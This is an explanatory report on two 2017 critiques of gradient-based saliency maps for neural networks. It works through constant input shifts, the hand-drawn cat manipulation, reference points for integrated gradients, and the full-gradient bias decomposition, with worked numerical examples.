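# Two 2017 critiques of gradient attribution: constant input shifts and the signal-versus-distractor problem

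## What gradient attribution maps are and what was said against them in 2017

A saliency map scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by its importance to one prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually a heatmap the size of the image. If the classifier answers "cat", the bright pixels should be the ones that mattered to that answer. Researchers want such maps because a neural network can have millions of parameters, and users cannot tell from its output alone whether the answer relied on the cat or on the sofa behind it. Gradient attribution methods are a large family of methods that make these maps from derivatives of a trained network's output. The simplest takes one backward pass through the network.

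In 2017, two groups of researchers at Google Brain and TU Berlin, with six members in common, argued in separate papers that many gradient attribution maps are misleading. The papers center on two simple examples, a constant shift of every input and a linear model with two inputs. Following them requires a little calculus and the definitions of about half a dozen methods.

### Neurons, gradients and importance

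The networks in question consist mostly of one kind of unit. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum on if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$y = \max(0, z), \qquad z = w^T x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. Image networks also contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of a group of neighbouring values, and the last layer gives one score per class.

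The gradient of a class score $f$ with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes a little and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass, using the chain rule from the output back to the input. For a single active neuron, the gradient is its weight vector $w$. A network of ReLU and max-pooling units is also linear around almost any input, since each ReLU there is either on or off, and the gradient is the weight vector of that local linear function.

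For example, a neuron has weights $(2, -1)$ and bias $-1$. For the input $(3, 1)$, the sum is $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$, so the output is 4 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave two reasons for reading the gradient as importance. First, for a linear class score $w^T x + b$, they considered it easy to see that the size of each weight "defines the importance" of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the gradient. Second, they wrote that pixels with large derivatives need to change least to move the score most, and that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object.

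That expectation had some support. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% without any training on object positions. The winner, which had such training, reached 29.9%. However, their procedure also applied colour segmentation to each map, so the 46.4% reflects the maps and the segmentation together. Raw gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote in *SmoothGrad* that the maps match the regions a person would pick out only roughly at best. They left open whether the noise accurately reflects the network or comes from a flaw in the gradient as a measure.

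### The standard methods

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model, the product of the gradient and the input is what feature $i$ adds to the sum, so it looks like a natural measure of contribution. But Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a feature with the value zero always scores zero. If black is coded as 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

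Both the gradient and its product with the input break down where the function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures from a reference point $x'$ (they call it a baseline) that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the input:

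$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With $x' = 0$, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral and requires 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

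Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came from a different idea. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the output score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and distributed it backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. Many rules for the distribution satisfy that condition. The basic one, now known as the z-rule, gives input $i$ of neuron $j$ a share in proportion to what it fed into that neuron, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$:

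$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, supplied a derivation. Deep Taylor decomposition takes each neuron separately, picks a root point $\tilde{x}$ at which that neuron's relevance is zero, and credits input $i$ with the first-order term

$$R_i = \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

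summed over all the neurons $j$ that it feeds. The root point plays the part of the reference point in integrated gradients, and the choice of it decides the rule. A root on the line between the zero vector and the input produces the z-rule; the nearest root in any direction produces shares in proportion to the squared weights, the $w^2$-rule. There is one complication. If one counts the bias as an extra input with the constant value 1, it enters the denominator of the z-rule and takes a share of its own, and the root point becomes the zero vector itself.

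The example neuron, whose output is 4, shows how far these choices matter:

| Method | Score of first input | Score of second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| z-rule, bias as an extra input | 6 | −1 | 5 (the bias takes the other −1) |
| z-rule, bias without a share | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from the zero vector | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| $w^2$-rule | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

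The second input is positive and its weight is negative, so it lowers the output relative to an input of zero. The $w^2$-rule still gives it a positive score, because the score is measured from the nearest root point, $(1.4, 1.8)$, and lowering the second input from 1.8 to 1 raises the output.

DeConvNet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, works like backpropagation except that at each ReLU it discards negative values in the backward pass and ignores whether the neuron was on. Guided Backprop passes a value back through a ReLU only if the value is positive and the neuron was on. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and works with any of the methods above.

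### Completeness, implementation invariance and an equivalence

Attribution methods are hard to compare because there is no ground truth for what a network used. One common test deletes the top-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls, but the score may fall merely because the network has never seen an image with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that with every empirical test they could think of, it was hard to tell a bad method from a bad model or from the effects of damaged data. They turned to axioms instead, two of which recur in the 2017 debate.

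Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the change in the output from the reference point to the input:

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In this report, an attribution is a saliency map that should satisfy completeness. LRP's conservation of relevance is the case $f(x') = 0$. Completeness gives the scores a unit and a sign, but it does little to determine how they are distributed across pixels. Montavon and colleagues noted that a map satisfies conservation whether it spreads the output evenly over all pixels or puts all of it on the first one.

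Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. The gradient meets this requirement because it depends only on the function the network computes, and the chain rule gives the same result through any set of intermediate steps. Integrated gradients therefore meets it too. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP violates it by replacing derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this claim. Several sets of axioms now single out integrated gradients, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

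For an important class of networks, however, LRP's z-rule and gradient times input are the same thing. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved this in an appendix for networks whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs and max-pooling, with biases treated as inputs. The proof goes backwards through the layers. The relevance of the output neuron is its own activation. The denominator of the z-rule, the sum of everything that flowed into the neuron, is that same activation, so the two cancel and input $j$ is left with $w_j x_j$, its derivative times its value. Suppose now that $R_j = (\partial f/\partial x_j)\, x_j$ holds at some layer. One layer further down the rule gives

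$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\, x_j \cdot \frac{w_{kj} x_k}{x_j} = \Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\, w_{kj}\Big) x_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\, x_k,$$

where the last step is the chain rule. Inactive neurons and inputs that lost out in max-pooling drop from the sums on both sides. The first two rows of the table above are the one-neuron case.

Any criticism of gradient times input therefore also applies to the z-rule in these networks. The claim that LRP breaks implementation invariance does not apply to this version, because its pixel scores depend only on the gradient and the input.

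### Function, signal and attribution

Attribution maps differ partly because they are meant to show different things. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) sorted the methods into three groups, and *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) kept the grouping.

The division between signal and distractor can be defined precisely for a linear model $y = w^T x$. Suppose each input is a sum $x = s + d$. The signal $s = a y$ varies with the quantity $y$ that the model predicts, in the direction of a vector $a$ called the pattern. The distractor $d$ contains no information about $y$ but overlaps with the signal. The weight vector $w$, called the filter, extracts $y$ from $x$.

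- A map of the function shows how the model gets its output from the input. For the linear model that is $w$, and the raw gradient delivers it.
- A map of the signal shows the part of the input that the model detected, $a y$. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop aim at this, and so does PatternNet, a method from the same paper.
- An attribution shows how much each component of the signal contributed to the output, $w \odot a y$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and gradient times input belong to this group, along with PatternAttribution, the companion to PatternNet.

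SmoothGrad belongs to the same group as whichever method it averages. Methods are grouped by what they aim to show, which they can fail to show. For example, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop both return the filter in a linear model, because it has no ReLUs for them to treat differently from the plain gradient.

### The two critiques

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues showed that adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel it leaves every prediction unchanged but changes many attributions. They proposed a further axiom, input invariance, which says that a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does.

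In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), the earlier of the two papers, Kindermans and colleagues argued that even in a linear model, the direction of the gradient depends largely on the distractor the model has to cancel, so it does not show the direction of the signal. They concluded that estimating the signal requires the data as well as the weights, and built PatternNet and PatternAttribution to do this.

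Implementation invariance does not settle the constant-shift case, because the networks before and after the shift are different functions. The second gives the same output for the shifted input as the first gives for the original. Affine scale invariance, an axiom that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists for integrated gradients, comes closer. Under this axiom, the scores stay the same if the input and the reference point both shift and the model is adjusted to match. Whoever chooses the reference point decides whether it shifts with the data.

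The two claims are separate, and a map can pass one test and fail the other. The raw gradient passes the shift test because the two networks have identical weights, but it returns the filter instead of the signal. Gradient times input can do the opposite. If the data for a linear model contain no distractor, then $x = a y$ and the method gives the correct attribution, $w \odot a y$, but adding a constant to those data changes the map without changing the predictions.

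## Shifting the MNIST pixel range: same predictions, different maps

Image files record brightness as numbers, and the choice of number for black is a convention. One program may use 0 for black and 1 for white, while another uses −1 for black and 0 for white, and a network can learn equally well from either. In the main experiment of *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network, lowered every pixel value by 1, adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, and compared the saliency maps from before and after.

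Kindermans and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 2 November 2017 and submitted it to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Google's page for the paper lists it under a workshop at NIPS 2017, another such conference. The paper appeared in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Explainable AI*.

### Two networks with the same predictions

Let $f_1$ be a trained network and $m$ a constant vector, the same for every image, so that the shifted version of an image $x$ is $x + m$. A neuron in the first layer of $f_1$ computes $w^T x + b$ before its ReLU. The second network, $f_2$, keeps all the weights of the first and changes only the bias of each first-layer neuron:

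$$b' = b - w^T m.$$

Given the shifted image, the neuron in $f_2$ computes

$$w^T (x + m) + b - w^T m = w^T x + b,$$

which is what its counterpart in $f_1$ computes for the original image. The later layers receive only the outputs of the first layer, so nothing further along changes either, and $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every image. The gradients agree too. The same ReLUs are on in both networks and the weights are identical, so the chain rule multiplies the same numbers.

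A single neuron with two input pixels illustrates the effect on the maps. Its weights are $(2, 1)$ and its bias is 0. The first pixel is white and the second black, so on the 0-to-1 scale the input is $(1, 0)$ and the output is 2. The shift $m = (-1, -1)$ changes the input to $(0, -1)$. The bias becomes $0 - (-2 - 1) = 3$, so the output is still $0 - 1 + 3 = 2$. The gradient is $(2, 1)$ in both cases.

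Gradient times input gives $(2, 0)$ for the first network and $(0, -1)$ for the second. According to the first map, the white pixel produced the whole output. According to the second, the white pixel did nothing and the black one counted slightly against the result. In general the shifted map is

$$(x + m) \odot \nabla f = x \odot \nabla f + m \odot \nabla f,$$

so the shift adds $m \odot \nabla f$ to the original map. When $m$ is −1 everywhere, the new map is the old one minus the raw gradient.

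Integrated gradients gives the same pair of answers if the reference point is the zero vector. In the second network, the zero vector stands for two white pixels, and the output there is 3. The neuron stays on from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, so the average gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the scores are $(0, -1)$. They add up to −1, which is the change in the output from 3 to 2. Completeness therefore holds in both networks, but the input is compared with black pixels in the first and white pixels in the second.

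If the reference point is instead an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data, it is $(0, 0)$ for the first network and $(-1, -1)$ for the second. The difference between input and reference is then $(1, 0)$ for both networks, and both maps are $(2, 0)$.

The result of the z-rule in layer-wise relevance propagation depends on how the bias is handled. If the bias counts as an extra input, the rule equals gradient times input, and the remaining 3 is assigned to the bias. If the bias gets no share, the rule divides the output of 2 among the pixels in proportion to $w_i x_i$. In the second network those products are 0 and −1, so the black pixel is assigned the full 2.

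| Method | First network, input (1, 0) | Second network, input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Raw gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, darkest pixel value | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| z-rule, bias as an extra input | (2, 0), bias 0 | (0, −1), bias 3 |
| z-rule, bias without a share | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

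### The experiment on handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. Kindermans and colleagues trained the first network, a perceptron with three layers of 1024 ReLU neurons each. They call it a convolutional network, but the architecture they describe is fully connected. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, on pixels coded from 0 to 1. The second network received pixels from −1 to 0. Adding the sum of each first-layer neuron's weights to its bias corrects for this shift of −1 at every pixel.

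Both networks reached 98.3% accuracy. The accuracies match by construction, so the second network needed no separate training. Better MNIST networks existed at the time, but Kindermans and colleagues remarked that the gap does not significantly influence their findings. The algebra supports this, since it holds for any network whose first layer has adjustable biases.

They then ran each method on both networks, first alone and then with SmoothGrad on top:

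| Method | Same map from both networks? | Same map with SmoothGrad? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backprop | Yes | Yes |
| PatternNet | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, black image | Yes | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root point (LRP) | No | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution's root point | Yes | Yes |

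The "black image" is the darkest-pixel reference from the example. Kindermans and colleagues computed it from the data after the shift, so it shifted with the data. Whether a reference point should shift is disputed. PatternAttribution passes because it takes its root point from covariances in the data, which do not change when every image shifts by the same amount.

SmoothGrad does not change whether a method passes or fails. It averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, and adding noise to the shifted image is the same as shifting a noisy copy of the original. The shift therefore affects each map in the average the same way it affects a single map. For gradient times input, the difference between the two averages is $m$ times the average gradient.

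Kindermans and colleagues judged by eye whether the two networks' heat maps were identical and did not measure the distance between them. This hardly matters for the verdicts in the table, since one can derive each of them mathematically. The pictures are weaker evidence about how much the shift would matter to someone using the maps, for example how often it changes which pixels rank highest.

The coding of MNIST suggests that the change can be large, because most of an MNIST image is background. In the 0-to-1 code, black pixels have the value 0, so gradient times input can only give scores to the strokes of the digit. In the shifted code, fully white pixels have the value 0 and get a score of 0, while each background pixel scores minus its gradient, so the map moves from the strokes to the background. Integrated gradients from the zero vector has the same property because it also multiplies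 by the pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues' example of a black ball on a white background shows the same problem, and a constant shift determines which features it affects.

### Why the raw gradient passes

The raw gradient passes this test because it depends only on the weights and on which ReLUs are on, and the shift changes neither. Guided Backprop handles ReLUs differently in the backward pass, but it also depends only on the weights and on which ReLUs are on. PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with patterns, which are the same for both networks. None of the three methods multiplies its result by the pixel values, so the shift does not change their maps.

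The same property makes the raw gradient blind to changes that do matter. If the bias of the example neuron rises from 0 to 3 while the input stays at $(1, 0)$, the output rises from 2 to 5 and the gradient remains $(2, 1)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, made this point for a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = w_1 \max(0, w_0 x + b_0) + b_1.$$

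The model's gradient does not change when $b_0$ changes slightly or when $b_1$ changes by any amount. The gradient therefore stays the same when a shift has no effect on the model, but it is less sensitive than the model to a bias that changes the prediction. A test for unwanted changes in the map will not detect this lower sensitivity.

Kindermans and colleagues also claimed that the methods in this group fail when the two networks have different weights, even if the networks make identical predictions for every input. Guided Backprop and PatternNet can fail this way because they depend on how a network computes its output, but the raw gradient cannot because it satisfies implementation invariance.

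### Input invariance as an axiom

Kindermans and colleagues drew the axiom of input invariance from this experiment. For the constant shift it amounts to an equation. If $S(f, x)$ is the map that a method produces for network $f$ and input $x$, then the method should satisfy

$$S(f_2, x + m) = S(f_1, x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad f_2(x + m) = f_1(x) \text{ for all } x.$$

The argument for requiring the same maps is that the pixel range doesn't affect the decision. If one hospital stores its scans with values from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 0, and their networks agree on every patient, any difference between the maps comes from how the scans are stored.

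Integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline does not satisfy this equation, but it still satisfies implementation invariance because the two networks are different functions of the raw input values. Given the input $(1, 0)$, the first example neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 5.

Implementation invariance does apply if one counts the shift as part of the model. Let $g(x) = f_2(x + m)$, which lowers every pixel by 1 and then runs the second network. As a function of the original pixels, $g$ is the same as $f_1$. Its gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(2, 1)$ and gradient times input is $(2, 0)$, so the two maps agree. They differ again if one takes the gradient with respect to the shifted pixels and multiplies it by the shifted values. One practical way to keep the maps consistent is to fix one pixel code for explanations and differentiate through the preprocessing. This doesn't settle whether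 the zero of that code is a sensible point of comparison.

The input invariance axiom also depends heavily on which transformations it covers. The raw gradient passes the shift test and gradient times input fails it, but a change of scale reverses both results. When both pixels of the example neuron have the value 1, the output is 3. If we record the second pixel in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 10, and dividing its weight by ten keeps the output at $2 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 10 = 3$. The raw gradient changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 0.1)$, while gradient times input stays at $(2, 1)$ because the factor of ten cancels in the product.

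Such rescaling is common, for instance when features in different units are divided by their standard deviations, so a general form of the axiom would count against the raw gradient as well. Kindermans and colleagues claimed only to show that at least one transformation causes many methods to attribute incorrectly. Even among constant shifts, the uniform one is a mild case, and a shift in the shape of a picture makes the black-image reference fail too. Although failing the axiom counts against a method, passing it is not enough. In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) caution that a method can satisfy the usual axioms without producing a meaningful or useful explanation, and the raw gradient, which passes easily, is an example.

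### The share of the bias

The example neuron's gradient-times-input attributions summed to 2 before the shift and −1 after it, although the output was 2 both times. The bias accounts for the difference of 3. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a deep network's output can also be split into contributions from the input and the biases.

They began with a ReLU network that has no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$ as well. If $k = 1 + \epsilon$ for a very small $\epsilon$, the output grows by $\epsilon f(x)$. The first-order Taylor expansion puts the same growth at $\epsilon\, \nabla f(x)^T x$, so

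$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)^T x,$$

and the scores from gradient times input add up to the output. To include biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treated each one as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. The identity then becomes

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^T x + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}\, b_k,$$

where the sum runs over every bias in the network. The first term is the total of gradient times input, and the second is the part of the output that no pixel receives.

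A constant shift moves credit from one term to the other. It changes the first term by $\nabla_x f^T m$. The bias of each first-layer neuron $k$ changes by $-w_k^T m$, which alters the second term by

$$-\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}\, w_k^T m = -\nabla_x f^T m,$$

since the chain rule builds the input gradient out of exactly these pieces. The two changes cancel. In the example, the pixels lose 3 and the bias gains 3. How much of an output "comes from the input" and how much from the biases is thus partly an effect of the pixel code.

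Srinivas and Fleuret proposed keeping both terms. Their full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and one value, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} b_k$, for each bias. They also count implicit biases, such as the running averages that batch normalisation subtracts, and report that in practice these are often much larger than the explicit ones. For the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, integrated gradients from zero gives the input a score of 1. The full gradient, which uses no reference point, gives the input 0 and assigns the 1 to the constant at the front.

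For the example neuron, the pixel part of the full gradient is $(2, 1)$ in both networks, but the bias share is 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The full gradient changes under the shift, so on a strict reading it fails input invariance. But the transfer of credit appears only in the part that refers to neurons, and the pixel part is unchanged.

Srinivas and Fleuret needed the extra values because, they argued, no ordinary saliency map can satisfy both weak completeness and weak dependence. Weak completeness means that some rule, not necessarily addition, can calculate the output from the map and the input. Weak dependence means that the map stays constant while the input stays within a region where the network is linear. For an image with $D$ pixels, the network in such a region is $w^T x + b$, which has $D + 1$ parameters, while the map has only $D$ entries. Two different linear functions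 must therefore share a map, and no rule can recover both functions' outputs from that map and the input. This counting argument assumes that the map depends continuously on the parameters, which is a mild condition. A version with a reference point fails for the same reason, except in special cases such as a network without biases, or an input and reference point in the same linear region.

Their example of what goes wrong is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients from zero gives the scores $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The second feature therefore ranks higher at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the first at $(4, 4)$, although the same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies at both points. This is strange if importance means sensitivity. It may not seem strange if the scores are meant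 to account for the function's whole rise from zero, because most of the path to $(1.5, 1.5)$ runs through the region where the second feature counts for more.

Input invariance, the 2017 axiom, is compatible with completeness for constant shifts. Integrated gradients with the darkest-pixel reference satisfies completeness and gives identical maps on both MNIST networks. Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, which suggests that it conflicts with completeness. But the impossibility result rules out maps that stay constant within each linear region, and a map can pass the shift test even if its scores vary within a region, as those of integrated gradients do.

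To obtain a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the full gradient into a map called FullGrad, meant for convolutional networks. There the bias values of each filter form a grid that one can enlarge to the size of the image. The map is

$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{l} \sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b(x)_{l,c}\big),$$

where $f^b(x)_{l,c}$ is the grid for filter $c$ in layer $l$, and $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result. Biases in fully connected layers have no position in the image, so the map does not fully account for them.

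In their tests on photographs, FullGrad did better than the raw gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Blacking out the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output of an ImageNet classifier least. Removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, reduced accuracy most. The advantage depends on $\psi$. A version without absolute values worked better for turning an image of an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, because that task depends on the sign of the evidence.

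FullGrad does not solve the shift problem, however. Its first term is gradient times input, which changes with the pixel code, and the bias terms cannot compensate. Each filter has a single bias, repeated at every position, so a uniform shift multiplies the filter's whole grid by one number, except at the image's edges, and rescaling by $\psi$ then removes that number. Leaving out the multiplication by $x$ in the first term would fix this wherever the biases are not zero. Srinivas and Fleuret mention that variant as a way to favour weak dependence over completeness, but they kept the multiplication because it gave the sharpest maps.

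## A hand-drawn cat in the explanation and the dispute over reference points

The constant vector $m$ in the two-network construction has to be the same for every image, but it can differ from pixel to pixel, so it can be a picture. The predictions and gradients still do not change. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues first used a checkerboard as $m$ and then a hand-drawn cat.

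### The checkerboard

The checkerboard targeted the one version of integrated gradients that the uniform shift had not affected, which uses an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data as its reference point. That reference point moves with a uniform shift, but it has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot match a checkerboard, which changes neighbouring squares by different amounts. The difference between the input and the reference point then contains the checkerboard, and integrated gradients multiplies by that difference.

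A two-pixel example shows this. The neuron from before has weights $(2, 1)$, bias 0 and input $(1, 0)$, with pixels coded from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to the second pixel only changes the input to $(1, 1)$, and changing the bias to −1 keeps the output at 2. The first pixel has not moved, so the darkest value in the data is still 0 and the reference point is $(0, 0)$. The neuron is off for the first third of the path from there to $(1, 1)$, so the average gradient is two thirds of $(2, 1)$. The shift therefore changes the scores from $(2, 0)$ to $(4/3, 2/3)$, which gives a third of the credit to the second pixel, even though it is black.

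On MNIST, the checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from integrated gradients with either reference point, and from deep Taylor decomposition with a zero root point. Among the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution gave the same map as before.

The problem is using one minimum for the whole picture. If we take the minimum separately at each pixel, the reference point in the example becomes $(0, 1)$, so the difference is again $(1, 0)$ and the scores are again $(2, 0)$. The average image of the dataset would also work, since each of its pixels shifts by the same amount as the corresponding input pixel.

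### Solving for the cat

For the second picture, Kindermans and colleagues started from the map they wanted and worked backwards. As before, gradient times input gives the shifted image the map $(x + m) \odot \nabla f_1(x)$. Setting this equal to a desired map $\hat{s}$ and solving for the shift gives

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f_1(x)} - x,$$

where the division is entry by entry. The gradient must be nonzero wherever the desired map is. Here $x$ is one chosen digit, and the resulting $m$ is then the constant shift for the whole dataset.

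Suppose the desired map for the two-pixel neuron is $(0, 1)$, which gives all the credit to the black pixel. Then $m = (0/2 - 1,\; 1/1 - 0) = (-1, 1)$. The new input is $(0, 1)$, the new bias is $0 - (-2 + 1) = 1$, and the output is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, as before. Gradient times input is now $(0, 1)$.

In the experiment, they clipped $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Without clipping, the map would have shown only the cat. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the same limit to the neuron.

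| | Original | Shift (−1, 1) | Clipped shift (−0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.4, 0.3) |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.4, 0.3) |
| Integrated gradients, reference point shifted by $m$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Clipping weakens the cat but does not remove it. On the black background inside the cat's outline, the formula gives each pixel a shift with the same sign as its gradient. Clipping keeps that sign, so the product of shift and gradient is still positive. A white stroke of the digit outside the cat would need a shift of −1 to disappear from the map, but clipping limits the shift to −0.3, so the stroke keeps 70% of its score.

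The cat was visible in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with either the zero vector or the black image as the reference point, and deep Taylor decomposition with a zero root point, but not in PatternAttribution's map. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that all methods except PatternAttribution failed, but this applies only to the attribution methods they were comparing. The cat doesn't affect the raw gradient, Guided Backprop or PatternNet, for the same reason that the uniform shift doesn't.

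The trick has limits as a way to deceive someone. The formula fits one image, so another digit with a different gradient gets a less exact cat. The trick also relies on a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives the whole image and has its own bias. A convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, so it generally cannot cancel a cat-shaped shift, and a deceiver would have to add a separate step that subtracts the cat first. Kindermans and colleagues expected a person looking at the map to catch this particular manipulation. They were more worried about audio and language models, where nobody can check by eye whether the scores look sensible.

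### Moving the reference point as well

The main objection to both experiments is that they move the data and leave the reference point where it was. Suppose we measure the first network from $x'$ and the second from $x' + m$. The difference between input and reference point is

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x',$$

and every point on the new path is an old point plus $m$, where the second network has the same gradient as the first had at the old point. Both factors in integrated gradients are unchanged, so the scores are identical for any shift, including the cat. The last row of the table is an example.

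Tan (2022) made this objection in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. The black image changes with the shift while the zero vector stays fixed, which in his view "lacks fairness". He repeated the uniform experiment with a shift of 0.5, moved the zero reference point by the same amount, and recovered the original map. He then tried a cross-shaped shift and reported that moving the reference point did not recover the original map.

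The second result cannot be right for a network with a fully connected first layer and correctly adjusted biases, because the identity above holds for every $m$. It could arise in a convolutional network, whose shared biases cannot cancel a cross-shaped shift. Tan's explanation relies on a curve of the network's uncertainty over inputs that have the same value at every pixel. After such a shift, the counterpart of a uniform input is no longer uniform, so it does not lie on that curve, but this does not show that the original map is lost.

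The principle behind the objection is older than the dispute. Economists who study cost sharing ask how to divide the cost of a joint service among users with different demands. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi translated this problem into attribution, with the model as the cost function, the features as users and the scores as their shares. One of the axioms they took over, which Friedman and Moulin had used in a 1999 paper on cost sharing, is affine scale invariance. Let $T$ change the units of feature $j$ from $x_j$ to $c x_j + d$, and let $g$ be the model adjusted to the new units:

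$$g(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = f\Big(x_1, \ldots, \frac{x_j - d}{c}, \ldots, x_n\Big).$$

The axiom requires, for every feature $i$,

$$s_i(Tx,\, Tx',\, g) = s_i(x,\, x',\, f).$$

Setting $c = 1$ and $d = m_j$ for each feature in turn gives the constant shift. The two axioms differ only in that the equation for input invariance has no reference point.

Sundararajan and Najmi use temperature as an example. Suppose a model adds half a point to a risk score for each degree Celsius. On a day of 30 °C, measured from a reference day of 20 °C, temperature scores 5. In Fahrenheit the two days are 86 and 68 degrees and the weight is $0.5/1.8$, so the score is again 5. Scaling by $c$ multiplies the distance from the reference point by $c$ and divides the derivative by $c$, while adding a constant $d$ to both points leaves the distance unchanged. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same attributions under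 both changes of scale and shifts, which neither the raw gradient nor gradient times input does. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already proved this property for a class of path methods that includes the cost-sharing method from which integrated gradients descends.

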